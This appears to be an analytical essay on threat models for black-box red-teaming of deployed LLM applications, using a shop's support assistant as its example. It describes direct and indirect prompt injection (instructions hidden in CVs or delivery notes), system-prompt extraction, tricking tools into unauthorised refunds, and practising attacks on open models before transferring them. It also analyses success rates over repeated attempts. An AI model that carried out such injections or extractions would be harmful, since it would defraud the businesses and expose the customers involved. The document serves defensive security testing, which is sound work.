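# The Threat Model for Black-Box Red-Teaming of a Deployed LLM Application: What the Attacker Can Query and What Is at Risk

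## The parts of an LLM application and the terms of a threat model

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points before a real attacker does. When testers red-team applications built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, they often assume the attacker is an outsider who can send messages to the live service and read its replies. The attacker can vary the messages and keep sending them for as long as money and the service's limits allow. Testers call this black-box red-teaming because they can't see inside the system.

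A threat model is a statement of what the defender wants to protect, who the attacker is, what that attacker knows and can do, and what the defender has decided to leave out. Which attacks look realistic depends a good deal on these details. The vocabulary comes partly from ordinary software security and partly from machine-learning research, and some of the borrowed terms, including "replay" and "fuzzing", have changed meaning.

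### A shop's support assistant

Suppose an online shop puts a support assistant on its website. The shop rents the language model from a provider and builds four things around it. The first is a system prompt, a text that the shop's developers write and that goes before every conversation. It sets out the assistant's job, tone and rules, for instance that refunds above a certain sum need a member of staff. The second is a store of documents on the returns policy, which the shop's code searches for passages relevant to a customer's question. The other two are tools, which are functions that the model can call. One looks up orders and the other issues refunds. For each tool, the model receives a tool schema, which gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments.

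The deployed application consists of the model, the system prompt, the data, the tools and the surrounding code, in live use. The bare model, reached through the provider's programming interface (API), is a different target because it lacks the shop's system prompt, data and tools.

Suppose a customer writes to ask where a parcel is and whether the shoes in it can go back.

1. The customer's browser packs the message into a request, adds an identifier that ties it to a logged-in account, and sends it to the shop's endpoint, the network address that accepts requests and returns replies.
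2. The shop's code checks the login and counts the request against a rate limit. It may also run a guardrail here, a rule or filter meant to block unwanted inputs or outputs.
3. The code fetches passages from the returns-policy store and builds one long text for the model: system prompt, tool schemas, policy passages, the earlier conversation and the new message.
4. The model produces text that asks for the order-lookup tool with a certain order number. The model runs nothing itself. The shop's code reads that text, queries the order database and adds the result to the model's input.
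5. With the order record now in front of it, the model produces an answer, which the code may filter once more before returning it to the browser.

The customer sees the question and the answer. Everything else that the model received is hidden context.

Step 3 combines trusted text, the system prompt written by the shop's developers, with untrusted text, the customer's message. Step 4 also mixes the two, but less visibly, because the order record comes from the shop's own database but contains a delivery note that a customer typed. The returns-policy store is trustworthy only while staff alone can edit it. If the shop later adds product reviews to the store, strangers will be writing part of the model's input.

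### Why the model does not keep instructions and data apart

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many of the weaknesses of LLM applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. It compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

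The comparison with SQL injection helps only up to a point. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command beforehand so that the database engine treats the user's text only as a value. In December 2025 David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that LLMs have no basis for such a fix. A database engine handles commands and values differently by design, whereas a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, or mark which passages are data, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix the problem completely. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, a guide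 to threat modelling for LLMs, calls it "currently unsolvable".

Developers use special markers, called role tags, to show the model which text is the system prompt, which is the user's message and which is a tool's output, and training teaches the model to rank them in that order. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags affect the way the model represents text internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations alone. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. On average, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning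 under the correct tags, 83% without any tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user tags. In that last case, it gave the same passages only a 2% probability of being user text. The classifier's results depended mainly on the style of the text and hardly at all on the tags. Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in other models and for other roles.

In principle, a model can be built to separate instructions from data. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed the first step of a model's processing, where each token becomes a list of numbers. They applied a fixed rotation to the numbers for data tokens and left those for instruction tokens unchanged, so the same word is represented differently depending on its role. To score the separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input and checked that the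 model carried it out only in the first case. On six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the score was 12 to 44 percentage points higher than with the standard design. Injection attacks succeeded less often, but some still worked.

The method also requires knowing beforehand which text is instructions and which is data. This suits an email client, where the emails are always data, but works less well for the shop, because the customer's message is untrusted and is also a request the assistant is meant to act on.

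### Injections and jailbreaks

In a direct prompt injection, a user's own message makes the model depart from the developer's instructions. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes the system prompt as setting an original task *t*ₒ and the user's message as asking for some other task *t*ᵢ. The injection succeeds if the model completes *t*ᵢ instead of *t*ₒ. This definition doesn't require harm, so a customer who gets the shop's assistant to write a school essay has carried out a prompt injection.

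An indirect prompt injection arrives through content that the model processes for someone other than the attacker. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction to the model in their CV. At the shop, the attacker would put the instruction in the delivery note. The user is innocent and may well be the victim. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a test suite for AI agents, assumes that the user's request is benign and that the attacker can write retrieved content and tool outputs but cannot change the system prompt.

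Vassilev and colleagues call the two underlying powers query access, which is the ability to send messages to the model, and resource control, which is the ability to change documents or pages that the model will later take in. An outsider at the chat box has query access by definition. Whether the outsider also has resource control depends on the application, and at this shop anyone who can place an order has a little of it.

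A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety rules forbid. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues count jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, while Ye and colleagues consider it the broader notion, since some jailbreaks do not imitate a more privileged role. For the shop, this classification matters less than whose rules are broken. Someone who jailbreaks the assistant breaks the model provider's rules and may get only what the bare model would have given them, but a successful injection against the refund tool breaks the shop's rules and costs it money.

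### The parts of a threat model

Shostack's approach to threat modelling starts with the questions of what we are working on and what can go wrong. A security test needs the second answer in some detail, and the usual parts are these:

| Part | What it settles | For the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Things whose secrecy, correctness or availability the defender wants to keep | System prompt, tools, outputs |
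| Goal | The outcome that counts as success for the attacker | For example, a refund on someone else's order |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows at the start | That a language model answers the chat |
| Capability | What the attacker can do | Open an account, send text, read replies |
| Budget | How many tries the attacker gets before cost, rate limits or detection end the attack | Whatever the shop's limits and monitoring allow |
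| Exclusions | Attacks the test leaves out | Stolen staff passwords, break-ins to the servers, tampering with the model's training |

*Just Ask* (2026), a study of system-prompt extraction, assumes an attacker who wants the content of the system prompt, knows only that a language model sits behind a chat interface, and may send many queries, subject to rate limits and cost.

Exclusions in a threat model can change what a result means. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also assumes a black-box attacker, but one who submits a single prompt and sees a single response, and it rules out attacks that adapt over several turns. A good score is therefore evidence that a system resists single-prompt attacks, but it doesn't show how the system would fare against an attacker who keeps trying.

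The budget also affects the reported attack success rate. This rate can mean the share of single attempts that succeed, or the share of goals that the attacker reaches within a stated number of attempts. The same attack can look weak by the first measure and serious by the second.

### What the shop stands to lose

The property at stake for the system prompt is secrecy. The shop's prompt contains the refund threshold and instructions for using the tools, and careless developers have put passwords and API keys in theirs. Vassilev and colleagues note that prompts can be regarded as commercial secrets because writing a good one may take expertise, though security guidance advises against treating a system prompt as a secret.

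The security goal for the tools is authorised use, so only people entitled to a refund should be able to cause one. Security engineers call a component a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks its privileges tricks it into using them. David C considers LLMs "inherently confusable" and suggests measuring the danger by asking what the attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. The post also passes on a design rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

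Suppose the order-lookup tool accepts any order number, and only an instruction in the system prompt limits the model to the customer's own orders. An attacker who gets the model to ignore that instruction can read other customers' orders. If the shop's code instead checks the order number against the logged-in account, even a successful prompt injection returns only the attacker's own orders. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, goes further and treats the model itself as a potential threat actor, so the application should deny the model anything it would deny an attacker.

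Several properties of the outputs are at stake. One is correctness, since a customer may act on what the assistant says about returns. Another is confidentiality, since a reply must not contain a different customer's address. Outputs also have commercial value. The shop pays for every reply, and a stranger can use the assistant as a free general-purpose model or collect answers in bulk to train an imitation. nccdavid pointed out that developers were already training other models on GPT-4's outputs. If other software uses the output to fill in part of a web page or build a command, a malformed answer can do damage that no reader would notice.

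This list leaves out availability. An attacker could slow the assistant down, or run up the shop's bill, with a flood of long requests. nccdavid counts the model's computing power as an asset for that reason. Rate limits and spending caps are the obvious first defence, as they are for any other web service.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). A black-box attacker has query access and little or no other knowledge, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces the system offers for normal use. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) similarly limits its attacker to public, documented interfaces,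 with no access to weights, source code, training data or internal infrastructure.

The scale applies separately to the application and to the model behind it. The shop's own developers have white-box access to the application, including its prompt, code and logs, but may have only black-box access to the model they rent. A tester who gets the system prompt but no code has grey-box access to the application. Black-box access also varies. Some APIs let the caller adjust the randomness of the output or return the probabilities behind each token, and both features help an attacker. A chat box on a shop's website normally returns only the final text.

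### Fuzzing

Miller and colleagues coined the word "fuzz" in 1990 for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a range that extends beyond what the program expects. A fuzzer does this to find violations of a security policy. It repeatedly generates inputs, often by altering earlier ones, and runs the target program on them until time runs out. A component that Manès and colleagues call the bug oracle checks whether the target broke the policy. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that produced something interesting as starting points for the next round.

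*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) extends the term to chat models. In its setting, the target is closed, enforces rate limits, and returns only final responses, and the attacker wants to succeed in as few queries as possible.

Two parts of the loop fit a chat assistant awkwardly: the unexpected input and, more seriously, the oracle. A text box accepts any sentence, so an unexpected input is usually good English with a meaning the developer didn't plan for. Early fuzzers only had to detect a crash, but an assistant that has stopped following its instructions still returns fluent text, which a person, filter or second model has to judge. Researchers can make this easier by putting a known marker in the prompt. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues put a random 16-character string in the system prompt and counted an attack as successful only if that exact string appeared in the output. An outsider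 attacking the shop has no such marker and no copy of the real prompt. *Just Ask* relies on consistency instead, expecting repeated attempts to yield stable text and different approaches to yield similar text. This test is reasonable but weaker, since a model can produce the same plausible invention more than once.

A programmer can also fuzz a program on their own computer all night without anyone knowing, whereas every message to the shop's endpoint uses up some of the attack budget and may leave a line in the shop's logs. David C advises defenders to watch those logs for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right.

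### Three kinds of replay

Replay means sending an earlier request again, and testers of LLM applications do this for three quite different reasons.

A model's output is usually random because it picks each token by a weighted draw, so a message that was refused once may succeed when the attacker sends it again unchanged. As nccdavid notes, if several runs return the same supposed secret, the attacker can also be more confident that the model did not make it up. Some applications fix the seed of the random draw, which makes the output repeatable. Resending the same input then gains nothing new, but an input that has worked once will keep working.

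A tester may also record a request that the browser sent, edit one of its fields and send it again. Besides the message, the shop's request carries an account identifier and perhaps an order number, which the tester can change to see whether the server checks them. This is traditional web testing. A failure to check these fields would be a flaw in the code around the model, and the same flaw could exist in a shop with no assistant.

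In the third sense, the attacker takes an attack that worked on one system and sends it to another. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks transferable. They make the black-box restriction somewhat weaker, because the attacker can develop the attack on a model with public weights, with full white-box access and no rate limit, and send only the finished attack to the shop. The earlier attempts don't count against the shop's limits or appear in its logs.

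Network engineers use "replay" differently. In NIST's glossary entry for *replay attack*, the attacker captures authentication messages sent between two other parties and resends them to masquerade as one of them. The standard defence is to make each message valid only once, for instance by numbering the packets and rejecting any number already received. This doesn't stop a repeated or transferred prompt, because the attacker sends a new, valid request from their own account and reuses only the wording. The edited request is closer to the classic attack, and one-time tokens can hinder it, but there too the attacker normally starts from their own traffic and doesn't need to intercept anyone else's.

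## What published threat models assume about the attacker

Researchers who attack language models usually state their threat model, including what they assume about the attacker, in a short passage before the results. These assumptions aren't evidence of what real attackers do, and an assumption may be common simply because it is easy to test.

### How three frameworks describe access

The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST (2025) lists four powers that an attacker of a generative AI system may have: query access, resource control, training data control (inserting or altering samples that the model learns from) and model control (changing the model's parameters, for instance through a public fine-tuning service). NIST considers query access alone, meaning the ability to send messages, enough to get forbidden output, extract the system prompt or other private context, and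 manipulate the model's tool calls. The taxonomy leaves conventional attacks on the platform to other taxonomies.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques from a US non-profit research organisation, allows for attackers with different levels of access to a model. These range from full knowledge of its internals to the use of a product that contains it, and an attacker may move between levels during an attack. A related entry, MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access*, explains that this matters because many applications use the same few models and so share their weaknesses. An attacker can look for a weakness through the provider's API and then attack the applications. For example, someone targeting the shop could open an account with its model provider and practise there.

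ATLAS also treats knowledge as something attackers acquire. Its reconnaissance entries include searching a company's papers and technical blogs to learn which models it uses. ATLAS gives each technique a maturity label, and the July 2026 version labels direct prompt injection "realized" and indirect injection "demonstrated", which is weaker. These details may soon be out of date because MITRE (2026) now releases the catalogue monthly.

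The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, divides red-teaming into model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and analysis of runtime behaviour in its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends that testers send attacks to the system's API rather than directly to the model, so that the test includes the filters, and that they use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system. It also recommends running each test several times and reporting the results as rates, because a model's answers vary.

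### Five papers beside the frameworks

The five papers in the table below, from 2025 and 2026, study attacks with different goals. *Just Ask* and Zoppi Serpa et al. try to extract text from the system prompt. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* looks for jailbreaks, as does Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tests three Anthropic models. *AgentSecBench* studies instructions planted in documents and tool outputs.

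| Source | Access | Prior knowledge | Attempt budget | Goal | Assets | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Just Ask* | Text in and out through a chat API | That the target is a language model | Rate limits and cost; 20 attempts per model in the experiments | Recover the prompt's content | System prompt | No explicit list |
| Zoppi Serpa and colleagues | User messages in a chat, over several turns | No copy of the secret | No number | Get the exact secret string | Secret in the system prompt | Tools, retrieval, memory, harmful content, real credentials |
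| *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* | Standard interface, final replies only | No internals of the target, but full view of a separate open model | Rate limits; as few as 25 queries in the experiments | Prohibited output | Outputs | No explicit list |
| Franco | Standard API, text only | No internals | Search settings, such as 12 rounds in 8 parallel streams | Harmful output | Outputs | No explicit list |
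| *AgentSecBench* | Writes retrieved content and tool outputs | System prompt, user's request and policy, in the formal definition | No number | Reveal a secret, override an instruction or trigger a forbidden action | Secrets, instructions, tools | Edits to the system prompt, changes to weights or training data, access to the running program |
| NIST | Any of four powers, including query access | From almost nothing to everything | No number | Disrupt service, corrupt results, breach privacy or enable misuse | Model, data and service | Conventional attacks on the platform |
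| MITRE | From a full copy of the model to use of a product | Whatever reconnaissance turns up | No number | Many, including theft, disruption and fraud | AI systems, their owners and users | No explicit list; conventional web attacks are in scope |
| OWASP | The system's API, with separate tests of tools and document stores | The published attacks | No number, but repeated runs | Expose data, trigger unwanted actions or produce unacceptable output | Data, tools, outputs | Conventional penetration testing, which other guidance covers |

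The attacker sends and reads text in four of the five papers, and cannot see the target's weights or internal states in any of them. This agreement is weaker evidence about attackers than it looks, because text access is also the easiest kind for a researcher to buy. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues chose the service OpenRouter partly because a single API key gives access to hundreds of models, and the test program only has to change the model's name to switch between them.

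In the same four papers, the attacker also has a second language model. In *Just Ask*, an AI agent writes the attacks, and in the study by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, a researcher steers an agent. Franco uses a model without safety training to reword requests, and *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* uses an open model to estimate which words will make the target refuse. Nobody has to write each attack by hand, so another attempt takes little labour. Readers can easily miss this because "black-box access" describes only the attacker's view of the target.

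The papers differ sharply on what the attacker knows. *Just Ask* starts from almost nothing, while the formal part of *AgentSecBench* assumes a good deal. It calls the system prompt *s*, the user's request *u* and the application's policy π, and it lets the attacker choose the planted text after seeing all three. A defence passes if, for every attacker with feasible computing power,

|Pr(violation given the planted text) − Pr(violation given harmless text)| ≤ ε,

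where ε is a small number and both texts carry the same permitted information. A defence that met this standard at the shop would hold up against someone who had already read the system prompt. The experiments check something narrower, namely whether particular marker strings appear in the output.

### Bare models and whole applications

Franco compares the test to an "external adversary probing a deployed endpoint", but its targets were bare models. The comparison is fair for the visible text, but the parts a shop adds to the model could make an attack harder or give the attacker more to gain. A shop's customer also writes only the user message, whereas someone who calls a bare model through an API can normally write the system prompt too.

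Zoppi Serpa and colleagues come closer to an application by fixing a system prompt and letting the attacker send only user messages. They accept that this does not reproduce the tools, retrieval or memory of a real product. In defence of the setup, they cite Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack and defend a secret, because attacks from the game also worked on real applications. That suggests a test on a bare model can uncover methods that also work on applications, but I would not expect a success rate measured on a bare model to hold for the shop.

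### Budgets in different units

When a paper gives the budget as a number, the number usually comes from the experimental settings, not the threat model. The numbers are also hard to compare. The MLCommons benchmark allows one prompt. *Just Ask* allows 20 attempts per model, but an attempt may be a conversation of several turns. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* uses budgets as small as 25 single queries. One of Franco's search methods runs up to 12 rounds in each of 8 parallel streams, or at most 96 reworded prompts for each harmful request.

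Zoppi Serpa and colleagues set no limit in their threat model. In one phase, their agent worked alone for about five and a half hours. When a provider's rate limit blocked a request, the test program retried after waiting 10, 30 and then 60 seconds, so the rate limit slowed the attack but didn't end it.

*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* objects that many earlier studies allowed the attacker hundreds of queries, which providers would not tolerate. Providers impose quotas and charges, and they may throttle or suspend an account after repeated failed jailbreaks. The objection is reasonable for large providers. Whether it applies to the shop depends on whether anyone there watches for failed attempts and on how easily a suspended customer can open another account.

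### The edited request and the refund tool

None of the five threat-model passages mentions an attacker who edits parts of the request other than the message, such as the account identifier. The papers' black-box attacker is therefore weaker in this respect than an ordinary outsider with a browser.

The frameworks treat this attack differently. NIST leaves it to conventional security, MITRE has an entry for exploiting public-facing applications, and OWASP lists parameter tampering among the tests for an agent's tools. OWASP also recommends combining AI red-teaming with conventional application testing. That seems right for the shop, because two teams that each test half of the request could easily assume that the other has checked the account identifier.

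There is a similar gap around tools. Of the five papers, only *AgentSecBench* treats tools as something to protect, and it assumes that the chat user is innocent. The other four assume a hostile user but don't put tools in scope. None of the five therefore covers a customer who tries to talk the assistant into an unauthorised refund, although NIST explicitly lists manipulating tools as an aim of direct attacks. MITRE adds that agents may have tools that their users cannot reach directly, in which case an outsider could use the chat to reach functions that the website doesn't offer.

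### Sorting attacks by stage and by type of system

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage of development or deployment at which they occur and identifies their entry points. This also roughly orders attacks by the access they require. Tampering with a model during training usually requires some access to its data or code, while an attack on the finished application may require only the chat box.

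The order is only rough, because the stage of an attack does not always determine the access it requires. NIST describes how an outsider might poison training data without entering anyone's systems. Publishers of large datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve. An indirect injection, by contrast, happens after deployment but requires control of a document that the model will read.

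*LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review by Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), also sorts threats by the kind of system. It covers 198 references, of which 156 propose attacks or defences and came from a search that returned 2,217. The rest were found by following citations. The review distinguishes six uses of language models: foundation models, fine-tuned models, chatbots, models integrated into other applications, systems that retrieve documents, and agents. It labels threats by whether they harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and gives each a severity level.

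This scheme describes access through seven design choices. The most relevant to an outsider are the origin of the prompt's input and the resources the system can reach. Others include shared infrastructure, software libraries and whether the model keeps learning in use. The shop's assistant is a chatbot, retrieves documents and acts through tools, so it belongs to three of the six types. Adding customer reviews to its document store would change the origin of the input but not the label "black-box". For a particular application, I think the design choices in Moia and colleagues are more informative than the label.

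### The argument over black-box testing

Black-box testing is useful because it gives the tester only the access an outsider has. If a tester gets another customer's address out of the chat, an attacker could do the same. The test also covers whatever filters, limits and monitoring the shop has put in front of the model.

Some evidence suggests that real attackers use simple methods even where researchers have developed sophisticated ones. NIST recounts a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing websites. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 that someone had altered to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in research. However, the study could have missed more skilful attacks, which might have fooled the detector completely and never appeared among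 the uncertain samples. The detector also classified images, so it is only loosely comparable to a chat assistant.

Critics of black-box testing worry mostly about time. A tester hired for a week may spend days working out which model the shop uses and what its tools do, when the developers could have explained both in an hour. A patient attacker has no deadline and can practise elsewhere. If the tester finds nothing, the shop can't tell whether the assistant is sound or the week was too short. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues call their own results one-way evidence because a leaked secret proves that the model can fail, while the absence of a leak shows only that the methods they tried did not work.

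NIST notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences they had tested against fairly weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke those defences. It says the main reason to study white-box attackers is to test defences against the worst case, even though few real attackers know that much about the system.

Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, raises an older objection. It holds that a cipher should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Applied to the shop, it means the assistant should be safe even after a stranger has read its system prompt and tool schemas. A black-box test can't establish this, since an assistant may pass only because the tester failed to guess the name of a tool. These details are also unlikely to stay secret, since *Just Ask* reports extracting prompts from all 41 models tested.

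Casper and colleagues made the related argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can inspect a model's internals can mount stronger attacks and learn more about why it fails. Their argument applies less directly to the shop, which can share its prompt, tool schemas, code and logs but not the weights of a rented model.

The shop can share these to help the tester find flaws and still rate each flaw by what an outsider could do with it. OWASP similarly recommends that testers send crafted calls straight to the layer that checks tool use, without going through the model, and query the document store with different users' credentials. If the store returns a passage that the user has no right to see, the test fails even when the model declines to repeat it.

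Suppose the tester calls the order-lookup tool directly and gets a stranger's order. An outsider can't make that call, so the tester next asks whether an outsider could reach the tool through the chat. OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers know the published attacks, and to rate the likelihood as high wherever an attacker can write directly to the model's input. By that rule, the missing access check is a serious finding even if all the tester's attempts through the chat failed. The tester may also try to reconstruct documents from a stolen copy of the database, but the rating for that attack has to include the chance that an outsider gets the copy, and the shop's threat model excludes break-ins.

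I think this answers most of the criticism, though the rating still involves judgement. An attack that works once in several hundred tries through the chat is hard to rate from low to high when the threat model doesn't specify how many attempts the attacker gets. OWASP warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because testers rarely saw it. It also gives a system little credit for resisting reworded attacks, because tools that generate them are easy to get.

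## What repeated and varied attempts gain the attacker

A standard formula shows how quickly small chances add up. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *k* tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 2%, the attacker has about an 18% chance of success in 10 tries and an 87% chance in 100. Suppose the shop's assistant resisted 98% of attempts to get an unauthorised refund in testing. On these assumptions, a customer would still have a better than even chance of getting one within 35 messages.

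### Why the average misleads

The formula assumes that all goals are equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose half of the attacker's goals have *p* = 4% and the other half have *p* = 0, perhaps because the shop's code checks the account number before releasing anything. The average is still 2%. After 10 tries on each goal, the attacker has reached about 17% of them, so it would be hard to tell this assistant from the first one with a short test. After 100 tries, the figure is only about 49%, and it can never exceed 50%.

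When goals differ in difficulty, applying the formula to the average success rate overstates how many goals the attacker achieves. Results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, fit this pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Applied to the 4.7% rate, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

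An error in the other direction is also possible, because an attacker who learns from each refusal may raise *p* as they go.

### What zero successes prove

If an attack's true success rate is *p*, then *n* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so a tester who sees *n* failures and no successes can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below roughly 3/*n*.

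In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment had failed in all 200 attempts. By the rule of three, the success rate was probably below 1.5%. At a rate of 1.5%, an attacker would still have a 78% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 failures in a row.

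The rule also requires the tries to be alike and independent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in a test of 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one try, the rule puts the success rate below 2.3% of scenarios. Running every scenario ten times would not justify dividing that bound by ten, because ten tries at the same scenario are unlikely to be independent.

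The rule also doesn't cover attacks that nobody tried. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The browser attacks it reports came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who practised on the newer model might do better.

### Measured success by number of attempts

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures, but nearly all of them concern indirect injections, so they apply more directly to the shop's delivery notes than to a hostile customer in the chat.

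The Fable 5.1 card, dated 1 September 2026, reports two tests. In the first, Gray Swan ran a fixed set of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. It had picked the attacks from public competitions because they worked across many models. The second test used Shade, an automated attacker trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan ran it unchanged on the newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic ran this second test with and without probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

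The table compares the measured results with what the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt. The row for Opus 4.6 comes from the same VentureBeat article as its coding result.

| Model | Test and safeguards | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong injections | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
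| Fable 5 | Fixed attacks, no probes | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 | Fixed attacks, no probes | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | Fixed attacks, no probes | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | Shade, coding, no probes | 2.68% | 200 | Almost 100% | 27 of 40 scenarios |
| Opus 5 | Shade, coding, probes | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 11 of 40 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1 | Shade, coding, no probes | 9.26% | 200 | Almost 100% | 31 of 40 scenarios |
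| Fable 5.1 | Shade, coding, probes | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 18 of 40 scenarios |

In the rows with large budgets, the attacker reached far fewer goals than the formula predicts. Shade averaged about one success in 49 attempts against Fable 5.1 with probes, but all 200 attempts failed in 22 of the 40 scenarios, so the successes must have been concentrated in the other 18.

The probes cut Shade's success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 by 78%, but reduced the number of scenarios Shade broke by only 42%. The second figure matters more to a shop facing a persistent attacker. VentureBeat's article reports a similar result for Opus 4.6, where safeguards lowered the breach rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

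Fable 5.1's 1.0% on the fixed attacks is based on only five successes, which Anthropic counted in 7,124 runs. That count is compatible with a true rate per run of about 0.02% to 0.16%. Anthropic's filters for dangerous cyber and biology requests also diverted almost a quarter of the runs to an older model, Opus 4.8, which gave part of the answer. The result therefore describes the product with its fallback model rather than Fable 5.1 alone.

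The two tests gave very different results for coding. The fixed attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.3% of cases after 15 attempts, whereas Shade succeeded on 9.26% of single attempts. The scenarios differ, and Shade had trained on the ones it was tested on, so the gap doesn't measure the value of adapting an attack. But it suggests that a low attack success rate on a fixed list is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can prepare. Anthropic gives the same warning.

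The measured attack success rate can also change while the model stays the same. In Gray Swan's test, the rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0% in July, according to The Decoder, and 4.8% in the September card. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and changed the role of its filters in the test.

Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card.

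TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct injections written by OpenAI's automated attacker, and more often when attacks arrived through tools and external content. If each try had that 0.05% chance of success whatever the goal, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. OpenAI reports a 91.5% refusal rate for the later GPT-6 Astra on its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither the injection result nor the refusal rate shows whether failures are spread across all requests or always come from the same few, in which case retrying the others would gain the attacker nothing.

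### A red-team study of three Claude models

The independent study *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested direct jailbreaks of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Five models from different companies judged the replies, and a jailbreak counted only if at least four of them rated the reply harmful.

All three models faced two kinds of attack. One was a single attempt using a persuasive rewording of the request. The other was a search in which the attacking model wrote several versions, kept the promising ones and developed them over up to three steps.

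| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The study counts a whole search on one request as one "attempt", however many messages the search sends. The search figures are therefore rates per goal within a budget and should not be used as *p* in the formula.

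About half of the search's successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step. If every request had the same small chance at each step, the three steps would have produced nearly equal numbers of successes. The extra successes at the first step suggest that some requests were easy and most of the rest were very hard, as in the example with *p* = 4% and *p* = 0.

Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or splitting it up, succeeded in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. An attacker who varies the message without learning from the replies seems to gain little if all the variations are well known.

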